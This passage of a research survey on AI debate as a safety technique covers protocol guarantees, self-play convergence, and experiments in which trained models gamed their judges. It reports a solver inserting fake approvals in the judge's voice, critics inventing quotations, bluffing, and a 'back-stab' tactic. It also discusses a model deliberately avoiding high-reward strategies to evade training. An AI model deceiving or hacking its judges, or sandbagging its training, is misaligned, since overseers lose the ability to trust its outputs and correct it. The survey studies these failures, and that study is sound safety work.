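A rule that let Bob win by doubting everything would be useless, so Alice also needs protection against false doubts. Suppose she truthfully says that a drug works. Her evidence is that at least two of three trials support it, and in fact all three do. With one split before the judge's ruling, the protocol would weight the three sources of reward at about 0.44, 0.67 and 1. The table shows Alice's average reward if she always picks the worst of Bob's estimates.

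| Bob's estimates | Initial draw | Change in Bob's estimate | Judge's ruling | Alice's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% for the drug, then 100% for each trial | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 40% for the drug, then 100% for each trial | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.58 |
| 40% for the drug, then 60% for each trial | 0.18 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.58 |

Bob does best in the first row, where he is honest. If he understates the drug's chances, he must either contradict himself later, as in the second row, or keep lying until the judge exposes him, as in the third.

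Completeness means that an honest prover with a suitable split can defend a true claim against any estimator, however powerful. The prover's average reward is at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), where *d* is the number of splits and ρ measures how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the subclaims. In the drug example, ρ is 1.5 and *d* is 1, so the minimum is 0.44.

Soundness limits what a dishonest prover can earn. For every strategy Alice might use, some estimator with moderately more computing power can hold her average payoff to about 0.45 times the share of questions she answers correctly. If she answers only 80% correctly, she earns at most about 0.36. A developer could therefore judge from the prover's average payoff whether training had worked. But the guarantee applies to the average over many questions, so a liar might still win on a particular one.

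### Claims that are true but fragile

The third row of the table shows why sensitivity matters. To make the drug 60% likely to fail, Bob had to make each trial 40% likely to fail, and the judge could easily expose an error that large. A split is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in each subclaim's probability change the conclusion's probability by at most ρ × ε. In this example, ρ is 0.6 divided by 0.4, or 1.5.

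Suppose Alice has a correct proof with 100 steps, all of which have to hold. Bob says that exactly one step is wrong and that each is equally likely to be it. This gives every step a 99% probability of being correct, only one point too low, but gives the whole proof 0%. With the same stakes as in the drug example, Alice earns just 0.01 for a true claim. A liar with an obfuscated 100-step argument earns zero, so their payoffs barely differ. Setting ρ to 100 would restore the guarantee for honest provers, but they would then earn only 1/10,000.

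The protocol therefore rejects true claims if the prover knows only fragile ways to support them. Long deductive proofs are the clearest example. The protocol handles accumulated evidence much better. If two thirds of the studies on a drug find that it works, a quarter of the favorable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If only 50 out of 99 studies are favorable, a single error overturns the majority and ρ is 50. The prover needs only one stable way to split its claim, and since it gets less reward for unstable splits, training should lead it towards stable ones.

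The designers argue that people should be suspicious of any conclusion that depends very precisely on many imprecise judgments. This argument is less convincing for mathematics, where a step can be certain. They suggest, among other things, having debaters write mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and using debate for the rest. Soundness doesn't require stability, so if developers wrongly assume that a problem has a stable split, the protocol may reject true answers but won't reward false ones.

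An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability using each subclaim's conditional probability given the answers to others. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the mistake, and the corrected definition uses each subclaim's overall probability. The two differ widely in the 100-step proof. Bob's overall probability for each step is off by only one point, but given that the other 99 steps are correct, his probability for the remaining one is 0%, which is off by 100 points.

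### Why the prover moves first

The prover-estimator guarantee applies to a Stackelberg equilibrium in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob responds. An honest Alice can go first because her strategy works against every Bob. The proof builds Bob's strategy by repeatedly consulting Alice's, so hers must be fixed before his. Conitzer points out that moving first makes no difference in a zero-sum game when players can commit to mixed strategies, but here Alice commits to a single strategy, so going first can't help her and may hurt her. For training, the designers recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that Alice always learns from a Bob who has adapted to her.

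In every approximate equilibrium of this kind, Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly. The proof assumes that she can answer every subclaim that comes up and that her splits are stable, and each assumption may fail on at most a fraction ε/ρ^(*d*+1) of questions. If ρ is 4 and there are five splits, guaranteeing 95% accuracy requires each assumption to fail on no more than about one question in 410,000. The players must also come within about 2.4 millionths of a point of their best possible payoffs, although a single debate can be worth up to one point.

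### Choosing a subclaim at random

In October 2026, Li and colleagues proposed a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob calculates ρ, the sensitivity of the conclusion to errors in her answers. If ρ is above an agreed limit, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues on it until the judge can rule.

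Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim, when in fact most of the 99 don't. At least 17 of those 66 must be misreported, so if Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a one-in-four chance of choosing a misreported paper, even if he knows nothing about the papers. In general, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false subclaim at each split, and so at least a 1/ρ^*d* chance of catching Alice after *d* splits. With ρ = 4 and five splits, that is one debate in 1,024. About 4,700 debates would catch a lie with 99% probability, whereas checking everything would mean examining about 9.5 billion final claims.

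Honest play is a dominant strategy here because Bob's method works even if he doesn't know where Alice has lied or what strategy she is using. The guarantee also holds for each individual question, not just on average. But honesty has only a slight advantage in a single debate, because an honest Alice always wins and an Alice who hides a lie well still wins 1,023 times out of 1,024.

The proof assumes the judge never makes mistakes. If the judge does, such a small difference could be hard to detect. Suppose the judge gets 1% of final claims wrong at random. Over 4,700 debates, an honest Alice would lose about 47 and a liar about 51 or 52. Chance alone would often produce a gap that large, so developers would need a far more reliable judge, many more debates, or claims with a lower ρ.

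Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that learns about human judgment only by asking questions can do much better. In the same example, any method that is right 99% of the time has to consult human judgment about 1,000 times, counting both the judge's questions and Bob's. Whichever final claims a checker tends to examine, it rarely examines some set of claims that would change the answer if they were false, and a liar can hide the flaw there. Li and colleagues call their protocol "instance-optimal" because this limit holds for each problem, not just the hardest ones. The proof assumes that the final claims are all different questions. A better protocol would have to use information about human judgment beyond its answers, or perhaps take advantage of limits on what Alice can compute.

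Stability may even make the opponent unnecessary. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) replaces the two debaters with a single prover. It considers computations whose result stays the same if a small share of the human answers are wrong, so the judge can check a random sample of answers and verify the rest of the work with mathematical tests. If a result can withstand errors in 5% of the answers, 90 random checks would expose a prover who had falsified more than that with 99% probability. This method doesn't assume that two equally capable models will oppose each other or that one of them will be truthful. But the prover and judge need an exact description of the whole computation beforehand, whereas Li and colleagues let Alice develop her argument during the debate. Fragile arguments are also a problem for a single prover, because the judge has to check every answer when the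 result depends on all of them.

### A first test with language models

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models on the 2025 version of prover-estimator debate. The models debated multiple-choice questions about long passages from the QuALITY reading test. Guan and Hou started with a Llama model with one billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and later tried versions with three and eight billion. Stronger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, acted as the judge. The estimator learned after every round of debates and the prover after every fifth, in line with the recommendation that the estimator learn faster.

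Neither player learned much. The estimator's errors went up and down without steadily shrinking, and its accuracy stayed around 60%. In a sample debate with the three-billion-parameter model, it gave probabilities near 50% at every level, even though it had access to the passage. The prover behaved almost the same as the original model, and its average reward stayed negative or close to zero. Its subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and in those cases even a correct ruling on the last subclaim reveals little about the original answer.

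Guan and Hou's experiments don't establish their claim that this results from a basic mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what standard training can learn, and not just from scale. The models were small, the debates had few levels, and the eight-billion-parameter model took four days to complete 120 rounds of training. Guan and Hou also trained the estimator directly on the judge's verdicts about subclaims instead of giving it the opposite of the prover's reward, so the two models were not playing the zero-sum game in the proofs.

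The experiment didn't include any arguments with deliberately hidden flaws either, as Guan and Hou acknowledge. It therefore doesn't show whether a trained prover could benefit from obfuscation. They recommend making the judge's verdicts reliable first, then training the estimator on a fixed set of well-formed subclaims, and testing hidden flaws only once both models can learn the basic game.

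## Does self-play training reach the equilibrium?

An honest equilibrium helps a developer only if training reaches it. Prover-estimator debate is meant to have one, but Guan and Hou's small models did not reach it. Even in a game with three moves, ordinary self-play can cycle around the equilibrium without converging to it. Some algorithms avoid this in poker-like games, but each relies on something that language-model training lacks.

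### Why self-play goes in circles

Suppose a model plays rock-paper-scissors against itself, and a win earns 1 while a loss costs 1. In equilibrium, it plays each move a third of the time. It starts with 40% rock, 30% paper and 30% scissors. Against that mix, paper earns 0.1 on average, scissors loses 0.1 and rock breaks even. Each update changes both copies of the model at the same time, adding a tenth of each move's average payoff to that move's probability, so paper rises to 31% and scissors falls to 29%. The last column of the table shows exploitability, which is how much the best possible opponent would win per game on average.

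| Updates | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 0.10 |
| 12 | 29.6% | 41.3% | 29.1% | 0.12 |
| 24 | 28.0% | 29.2% | 42.8% | 0.14 |
| 37 | 44.8% | 28.2% | 27.0% | 0.18 |
| Average of the first 37 strategies | 33.4% | 32.6% | 33.9% | 0.01 |

The model favors rock, then paper, then scissors, in a repeating cycle that takes it further from the equilibrium each time. By update 114 it has stopped playing scissors, and an opponent could win about 0.6 per game by always playing paper. Smaller steps slow this outward spiral, and infinitely small ones would turn it into a closed loop. *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2025) shows that with very large steps, play jumps from one pure move to the next in a fixed order.

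Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, proved that play can cycle under a large family of learning rules, in which players favor the moves that have earned the most so far, with some smoothing. If the equilibrium uses every move, play keeps returning close to where it started. Play can converge only if the game has a single equilibrium and neither player randomises in it.

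The best replies in the one-card betting game cycle, so a developer who stops training at an arbitrary moment might get a model that hardly ever bluffs or one that bluffs far too often. This is a reason to prefer debate rules whose only equilibrium is honest over rules whose equilibrium mixes honesty with bluffing.

### The average strategy and the last one

The strategy in the bottom row of the table is much closer to equilibrium than any above it. In general, how close the players' average strategies are to equilibrium depends on regret, the extra amount a player could have earned by using the best single strategy throughout. In a zero-sum game, the total the two players could gain by switching from their average strategies equals their combined regret divided by the number of rounds. If each has a regret of 100 after 10,000 rounds, that total is 0.02.

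But developers normally deploy the last version of a model, not the average. To play the average strategy, they would have to keep all the earlier versions and draw one at random for each game. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure that avoids this in two-player games by turning a method whose average strategy converges into one whose last strategy converges.

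Language is a difficult case because it has so many possible moves. If players see only the payoff of the action they took, as a debater does, the number of rounds required by Cai and colleagues' guarantee grows in proportion to the number of actions. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible messages of 20 words. The guarantee treats each message as unrelated to the others. A language model that learns from one message also changes how it writes similar ones, so training may take far fewer rounds than the guarantee requires, but the proof doesn't cover this case.

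### What works in poker-like games

Counterfactual regret minimisation is the standard method for solving games with hidden information. For every situation a player can face, it tracks each available action's regret, which is how much more that action would have scored than the player's current strategy, and it shifts play towards the actions with the most regret. Keeping regret low in every situation keeps it low overall, so the average strategy approaches a Nash equilibrium. The method needs to estimate what untried actions would have scored and to revisit the same situations many times, but in a debate almost every transcript is new. Versions for neural networks can estimate the missing values from sampled games, but the estimates are often too noisy to learn from.

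Regularised methods get the last strategy to converge by changing what the players optimise. *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning* (Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues, 2022) introduces magnetic mirror descent, in which each update balances expected reward against penalties for moving far from the current strategy and for being far from a fixed reference strategy, the "magnet". The magnet's pull turns the outward spiral inward. With payoffs between −1 and 1 and a pull of strength 0.1, the paper's theorem allows a step size of 0.1, at which the distance to the solution halves at least every 70 updates.

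The solution is an equilibrium of the modified game. In the one-card betting game, a pull of 0.1 towards choosing all actions equally often would make Player 1 bluff with about 37% of its low cards instead of a third. *NashDreamer* (2026) notes that exploitability therefore never reaches zero while the magnet stays fixed, and that there is no known proof of convergence when the pull is gradually weakened.

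Language-model training often includes a similar penalty for drifting from the starting model, which can preserve some honesty even where lying dominates. In Sokota and colleagues' formula, the odds of lying settle at the starting model's odds multiplied by *e* to the power of (the extra reward for lying ÷ the strength of the penalty). If the starting model lies 1% of the time and a lie always earns 0.1 more than the truth, a penalty strength of 0.05 limits lying to about 7%, while a strength of 0.01 lets it rise above 99%. The stronger penalty also limits everything else the model can learn from the game.

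The choice of magnet matters more when most actions are useless. In *EMAgnet* (Maidment, Lanier and colleagues, 2026), players had to walk across a grid to the square for rock, paper or scissors, or forfeit. A pull towards random play kept the model forfeiting, and once the pull was weak enough for this to stop, the model settled near a single move. With a magnet that followed a moving average of its own weights, the model avoided the problem and converged within 2 million steps. Language is more like the grid than like plain rock-paper-scissors, since most strings of words are worthless. Moving magnets can also fail by lagging too far behind. In *GARIP* (Savcı, 2026), training collapsed in 10 of 40 runs when the magnet was a snapshot replaced every 200 updates, but in none when it was a running average with the same mean lag.

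### Ordinary policy gradients do better than expected

Reinforcement learning for language models usually uses policy-gradient methods, which make rewarded actions more likely. Many researchers believed these methods were unsuited to games with hidden information. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé et al., 2025) compared three of them, including magnetic mirror descent and the widely used PPO, with four more specialised algorithms. The five games were Liar's Dice, in which players bluff about hidden dice, and four versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex with hidden moves. Across 7,000 training runs, none of the specialised algorithms outperformed the policy-gradient methods.

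Rudolph and colleagues suggest that earlier experimenters had tuned the policy-gradient methods badly, partly by rewarding varied play too little. They also caution that four of their games are similar and that other settings might have helped the specialised algorithms.

The result is encouraging for debate because developers may not need exotic algorithms. But the researchers chose the best of 50 settings for each algorithm and game by computing exploitability exactly, which was possible because each game has at most about 27 million situations that a player can distinguish. Nobody can compute exploitability for debates in ordinary language. A developer can freeze one debater and train a new opponent against it, but the opponent may fail to win because it trained badly. Matches between separately trained or earlier versions, like the cross-play that Kenton and colleagues measured, test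 a debater only against those versions.

*A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) gave the first proof that a policy-gradient method in self-play gets close to a regularised equilibrium. The proof covers the best strategy reached during training, which need not be the last. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a guarantee that training time grows only polynomially with the number of states. That is still far too long for debate, because the states include every possible transcript.

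### When the moves are sentences

*Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives a learning result for games with an enormous number of moves, such as debate. The player has *N* possible messages and can call an oracle, a procedure that finds the best reply to everything the opponent has done so far. The oracle must also be "smooth", meaning that it can add random noise to the payoffs before it picks a reply, which keeps the player from being predictable.

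With such an oracle, regret after *T* rounds grows only as the square root of *T* × ln *N*. For messages 1,000 bits long, *N* is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ but ln *N* is only 693, so about 70,000 rounds would reduce regret to 0.1 per round, ignoring constants. Without the noise, the best regret an efficient algorithm can guarantee grows with the square root of *N*, which here exceeds 10¹⁵⁰.

This result depends mostly on the oracle, which searches all possible messages and returns the best one in a single step. A language model produces a plausible message, with no guarantee that it is close to the best. The convergence also applies to average play, and the rules and the judge determine whether the equilibrium it reaches is honest.

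Chen and colleagues tried the idea on 100 reading-comprehension questions, with GPT-3.5 as both debaters and judge. They added noise to the scores the debaters saw and made the debaters' wording more random. The judge then chose the correct answer more often than in debates without either change (*p* = 0.045). This is weak evidence, because only one of the three variants they tested reached significance, and only narrowly. They also didn't train any models, so the experiment doesn't test convergence.

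Self-play with language models can also fail for simpler reasons. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) reports that when training scored the same response as both players' move, the learning signals cancelled out. The researchers instead had the model propose strategies for both players and rewarded it for being close to equilibrium. This reward requires a known payoff table, which a debate doesn't have.

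### What the debate safety case asks of training

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* requires a developer to show that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium before relying on a debate-trained model to do AI research inside a company. In such an equilibrium, neither debater could gain much by switching to any other policy. If rewards level off and the outputs look reasonable, the developer has evidence of a local equilibrium, where small changes in policy no longer help. The paper offers only weak evidence that training could then find the global one. Algorithms can quickly solve Stackelberg games small enough to write out in a table, but debate is too large to write out this way.

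Reaching equilibrium also requires the models to explore enough. A model could deliberately avoid strategies that would earn high reward, so that training never reinforces them. The researchers call the lack of a reliable safeguard against this a major gap. One check they propose is to freeze Alice's policy and keep training Bob. A large fall in Alice's reward would show that the pair had not reached equilibrium.

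An approximate equilibrium still leaves some wrong answers, so the safety case must also limit how often they occur. The safety case assumes that the model may use its remaining errors in the most harmful way it can. If the limit is 1% and the model takes 10,000 actions, the company must be able to withstand 100 such errors. Training continues during deployment to keep the error rate from rising. If that training cycled between strategies instead of converging, a low error rate one week would be weak evidence of a low rate the next.

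### Can language models play a mixed strategy?

Many of the equilibria in earlier sections require players to randomise. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested six recent models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on a version of matching pennies in which Row wins more by matching Column's choice and Column wins more by mismatching. In one condition, Row's prize for matching on "Top" was eight times the base prize. Row should still play Top half the time, because its mix has to keep Column indifferent and Column's prizes haven't changed.

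When allowed to reason, all six models instead chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of replies, as did 96% of people in a 2001 experiment. Against a Row player who picks Top 97% of the time, Column can earn 1.97 times the base prize on average, compared with 1.5 in equilibrium. Row's earnings fall from 1.88 to 1.03. With this large prize, the game is no longer constant-sum. In many of the replies that Foster read, the model worked out the equilibrium correctly and then gave reasons for picking a single move.

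Models also failed when told which probabilities to use. If one option was supposed to be more likely, the reasoning models chose it almost every time. Their choice frequencies were off by an average of 15.5 to 18.7 percentage points. Access to a random-number generator cut this to between 0.9 and 3.0 points. In the game, however, some models often did not use the generator. Against four of the six models, an opponent who had learned their habits could still earn about 4% to 14% more than in equilibrium.

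If two such models were given the equilibrium strategies for the one-card betting game, they would probably never bluff and always call, because each would choose the likelier option. They would avoid bluffing only because they failed to randomise, but an observer might conclude that the game rewards honesty. Their play could change once either model learned to exploit the other's habits.

### Do models act on the beliefs they state?

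Equilibrium analysis also assumes that players form beliefs about what they can't see and choose actions consistent with those beliefs. In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) tested three models with 12 to 14 billion parameters on five games, including Kuhn's three-card poker and Liar's Dice. At each decision, they asked the model for an action and then, in a separate prompt, for the probabilities it assigned to the opponent's possible hidden states.

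The models' stated probabilities were 0.250 to 0.288 away from the correct equilibrium beliefs, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap. An agent that never updated its initial beliefs would have been closer, at 0.17 to 0.23. The models' actions were best replies to their stated beliefs only 39% to 53% of the time, compared with 36% to 38% for random actions. In cases where the action mostly varied with the situation, Qwen beat chance by 19 percentage points and Mistral by 17, while OLMo did 4 points worse than chance.

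These figures don't prove that the models ignored their beliefs. The belief prompt described an opponent who couldn't be exploited, while the action prompt described no particular opponent, so the models may have imagined different ones. Kingston and colleagues tested small models, and neither they nor Foster trained any models on the games. Reinforcement learning might teach a model to mix its moves and act on its beliefs. If a debater's choice to bluff depends on details of the question that its opponent can't predict, it may not need a random-number generator.

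Equilibrium predictions are therefore most useful when one strategy beats the other against every opponent. If lying always earns more than honesty, training can come to favour it by comparing rewards, without finding the right mixture or modelling the opponent's beliefs. A prediction that one bet in four will be a bluff depends on many more conditions, and a model partway through a training cycle could bluff far more or less often.

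## Do models trained in debate learn to tell the truth or to bluff?

In a debate between a solver and a critic, a critic who objects to a correct answer earns at least as much as one who concedes, so training should teach the critic to object to correct answers. The solver should still learn to be right, provided the judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. The small models that Guan and Hou trained learned too little to test either prediction. Two other teams trained more capable models in 2026, and the solvers became more accurate and the critics less honest, as predicted.

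### Experiments before 2026

In the 2018 digit experiment by Irving and colleagues, a search algorithm chose every move, so neither player learned from experience. Later researchers mostly gave language models reading-comprehension questions. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes the usual design. Two debaters who have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words defend different answers before a judge who hasn't read it. As in the digit experiment, the debaters can't invent evidence, because the system verifies any quotations they take from the story.

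Khan and colleagues used this design in 2024. To make a debater more persuasive, they had it write several arguments and kept the one a judge model rated highest. Judges then answered more accurately, which suggests that skill in persuasion helped the true side more than the false one. But the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. Elasky and colleagues point out that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the text too, so part of the gain came from passing on evidence rather than exposing lies.

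Researchers at Anthropic tried training debaters on questions about stories in 2023, but this did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. Arnesen, Rein and Michael reported the first success, using the same kind of question, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). They expected better debaters to produce better verdicts as long as models' skill at refuting arguments kept up with their skill at making them. They assigned each debater an answer to defend, which was wrong half the time, so their result can't show whether a trained debater would choose the true answer for itself.

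A debater isn't lying if it defends a wrong answer that it believes. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tried to separate lying from honest error. They asked four models about moral dilemmas and other contested questions, and kept the 145 questions that every model answered consistently across rewordings. The models then debated each other, sometimes for their own view and sometimes against it, with a weaker model as the judge. All four were more persuasive when they defended their own view.

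This is only weak support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The judge chose the same side of a question about 85% of the time, whoever was arguing for it, so it probably had views of its own. If the debaters tended to share those views, they would have won more often when sincere even if their arguments were no better. When Carro and colleagues asked another model to compare the arguments alone, it rated the insincere ones as clearer and more relevant. Although the debaters had no training in debate, they already chose positions according to what would persuade, and tended to abandon their own view when told that the judge held the opposite one.

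### A solver and a critic trained together

In experiments at Google DeepMind published in August 2026, Kenton and colleagues let the solver choose its own answer. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both Alice, the solver, and Bob, the critic. The votes of a frozen judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, determined how Alice and Bob split the reward.

The problems were similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The judge could solve about 67% of them by itself. Alice started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so a weaker model supervised a stronger one for most of the training. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

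They compared debate with two alternatives. In one, Alice faced the same judge without a critic. In the other, a program rewarded her for matching the correct answer, which gives a rough upper limit on what any judge could achieve. The table shows the highest accuracy each kind of training reached on problems that weren't used in training.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Weak judge, no critic | 72.6% |
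| Weak judge, with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and the upper limit. But the gain was small, at two percentage points, and the analysis somewhat understates the uncertainty because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The debate result combines four runs with different settings, the result without a critic combines three runs, and the upper limit comes from a single run.

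The difference after the peak matters more. With a critic, Alice's accuracy stayed close to its highest level instead of falling as training continued. Developers who lack the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they need a method that keeps accuracy from falling if they train too long.

The judge's performance also remained stable for much longer in debate, whereas it fell steadily when there was no critic. Kenton and colleagues measured it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if the judge's verdicts always match the truth and 0 if they are no better than chance. A judge who approves nearly everything scores close to 0, even if most of the solutions are right.

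When Alice trained with only the judge, she learned to add comments judging her own solutions, written in the voice of the judge or of Bob, who wasn't taking part. These comments appeared in about 90% of her solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. One problem asked in how many orders a secretary who always types the top letter on a pile could type the remaining letters after lunch. Alice missed some of the cases and answered 128 instead of 704. She then added that Bob could find no flaws and that the judge would find the reasoning easy to follow, and the judge accepted the answer. During training, the judge's own explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

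Two simpler remedies failed. Asking the judge to pick the better of two solutions led to faster judge hacking. Making Alice write short numbered steps lowered her peak accuracy and made the later decline worse.

A steady win rate in self-play doesn't show that learning has stopped, because both players may be improving at the same pace. The researchers therefore matched versions of each player against slightly earlier and later versions of the other. Alice improved for roughly the first 40% of training and Bob for roughly the first 25%, but neither made consistent progress after that. If the players had been cycling through strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, each new version would have kept beating its opponent's earlier versions. The result is therefore evidence against cycling, but it doesn't rule out strategies that the players never tried.

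### What the critic learned

Bob didn't become honest. Early in training he often conceded that Alice was right, and by the end he rarely did. He learned to point out steps she had skipped, but also to quibble over the wording of the problem, such as whether "numbers" meant real or complex ones. The quibbles seldom won him a majority of the votes, but sometimes won one or two.

Kenton and colleagues tried two sets of instructions for Bob. One described him as an "Honest Broker" whose duty was to confirm correct solutions. The other told him to present the strongest evidence against Alice and never to suggest that she was right. Training produced the same behavior either way. Bob loses nothing when an objection fails, so *L* in the formula *G*/(*G* + *L*) is zero and the threshold is 1. Bluffing therefore benefits him unless the judge detects every false objection.

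The judge did see through many of them. In one debate, Alice correctly found the two values that made three logarithms a geometric sequence. Bob accused her of contradicting herself, but the judge worked through the algebra and rejected the charge. In another, Alice minimised an expression by using a value that no real numbers could produce. Bob identified the mistake in a few sentences, and the judge ruled against her. Such debates gave Alice a reason to avoid real errors, even though Bob would have objected whether or not she had made one.

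This balance depended on a word limit. In the preliminary runs without one, Bob won almost every debate through sheer length, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. The researchers then penalised critiques above 50, 100 or 150 words, and Alice's results were similar at all three limits. At 150 words, Bob was more aggressive, using bold type and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated. But a short limit also prevents him from explaining a subtle mistake properly. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to hack the judge unless the rules restrict them.

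The researchers write that Bob may lie and that the protocol is still working correctly when he does. After training, a developer would use only Alice's first answer. They compare Bob to a motivated defense attorney, who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. They concede that the real Bob fell short of this ideal, and that much of his criticism consisted of capital letters and demands that the judge rule against a "catastrophic" flaw.

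The argument for discarding Bob has a weak point, because Alice and Bob are the same model under different instructions. The researchers want debate mainly because rewarding bad behavior in training can make a model misbehave more generally. If so, rewarding the model for bluffing as Bob might affect how it behaves in other roles. The researchers leave the effects of debate training on deception to future work, so nobody yet knows whether the model would bluff only as Bob.

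### A weaker judge and an extra round

In a further experiment, Kenton and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited its explanation to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems alone. Bob's tactics then became much cruder. He routinely invented quotations from Alice's solution or falsely accused her of misreading the problem, using bold type and capitals, and this easily swayed the judge. His valid criticisms were almost always about copying mistakes.

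An unsound objection to a correct proof may be an honest mistake, but an invented quotation is hard to explain that way, because Bob had the solution in front of him and could have checked it. The judge also had the solution but didn't compare the quotation with it. In the story debates, software would have caught these quotations before the judge saw them.

Even so, the weakened judge's verdicts stayed more accurate with Bob than without him, and Alice was more accurate too. Adding a third turn, in which Alice could answer Bob's critique, further raised her accuracy, nearly to the level she had reached with the normal judge. The judge also focused more on the mathematics, although Alice's rebuttals were full of capital letters and accusations against Bob. The extra turn made no difference with the normal judge, probably because that judge already rejected most of the bluffs.

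### When instructions and rewards conflict

The researchers also instructed some players to mislead the judge. The table compares each player's instructions with its behavior by the end of training.

| Player | Instruction | Behavior after training |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | Give a wrong answer and hide the mistake | Solves the problem correctly |
| Bob | Confirm correct solutions | Objects to them |
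| Bob, before the weakened judge | Persuade the judge of the wrong verdict | Still invents errors |

At first Alice followed the instruction to be wrong, making subtle or blatant mistakes and sometimes saying that she was supposed to be wrong. Training then raised her peak accuracy to about that of an Alice with ordinary instructions. Her accuracy also rose without a critic, though in that case the judge's verdicts got worse, as before. Kenton and colleagues suggest that solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer.

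Bob kept following his deceptive instructions because they roughly matched what the reward already favored. This made the judge's verdicts worse, although Alice's accuracy improved about as much as it did against an ordinary Bob. In all three rows, the reward explains the final behavior better than the instruction does. The researchers call this a mild test, since a model that had learned a deceptive habit in earlier training might not drop it as easily as one that came from a prompt.

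They also checked whether Bob could tell right solutions from wrong ones by training him separately on solutions from a fixed Alice, using the correct answers. He learned to classify the solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the true verdict. Bob could therefore learn to recognise the truth, but the judge may have been too inconsistent or too resistant to persuasion for him to learn how to convey it.

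### A run in which the critic misled the judge more often

In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters on the harder problems from MATH, an older and easier collection of math problems. A solver proposed a solution, and a critic attacked it. In a longer version, the solver then replied and the critic spoke again. They ran the experiment with a weak judge (Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters) and with a judge as strong as the debaters.

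The solver's accuracy rose in every run. With the weak judge, it ended higher after debate than after training without a critic, but lower than after training on the correct answers. With the strong judge, the methods' results were hard to tell apart because that judge was almost always correct from the start.

Meanwhile, the judges rejected more and more correct solutions. After about 50 training steps on the longer debates, the weak judge's agreement with the truth dropped sharply. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional terms, calling correct ones incomplete or inadequate as proofs. It also learned what the researchers call a "back-stab", agreeing in its first turn that the solution appeared correct, then declaring it wrong in its last turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The same tactics worked on the strong judge, but more slowly and less completely.

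These results come from one random seed, and Wells and colleagues put more effort into the debate prompts than into the prompts for training without a critic. They regard the improvement in accuracy as encouraging but weak evidence, and say the judge hacking may be the more important observation.

### How dishonest criticism can improve answers

A solver can learn from a judge whose verdicts are getting worse because the training algorithm compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that score above average. Wells and colleagues, for example, subtract the average reward for each problem before updating the model. A critic that lowers all the scores together doesn't change how the attempts rank. The solver needs right answers to score higher than wrong ones.

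Suppose 80% of the solver's answers are right. The table gives invented figures for three critics, with the Matthews coefficient in the last column.

| Critic | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap | Judge's accuracy | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90% | 60% | 30 points | 80% | 0.33 |
| Harsh | 40% | 5% | 35 points | 51% | 0.30 |
| Overwhelming | 2% | 1% | 1 point | 21% | 0.03 |

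The harsh critic makes the judge wrong about half the time, but it gives the solver a slightly stronger reason to be right than the honest critic does. The overwhelming critic gives the solver almost no reason to be right, so the solver would learn mostly from noise. Unlimited critiques seem to have brought Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs close to this point. A dishonest critic is therefore tolerable only while its attacks succeed more often against wrong answers than right ones, and the rewards don't guarantee this.

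The choice of measure could partly explain why Wells and colleagues describe a judge that collapsed, while Kenton and colleagues describe one that held up. Wells and colleagues reported how often the judge was right, which drops from 80% to 51% between the first two rows of the table. Kenton and colleagues reported the Matthews coefficient, which barely changes between those rows.

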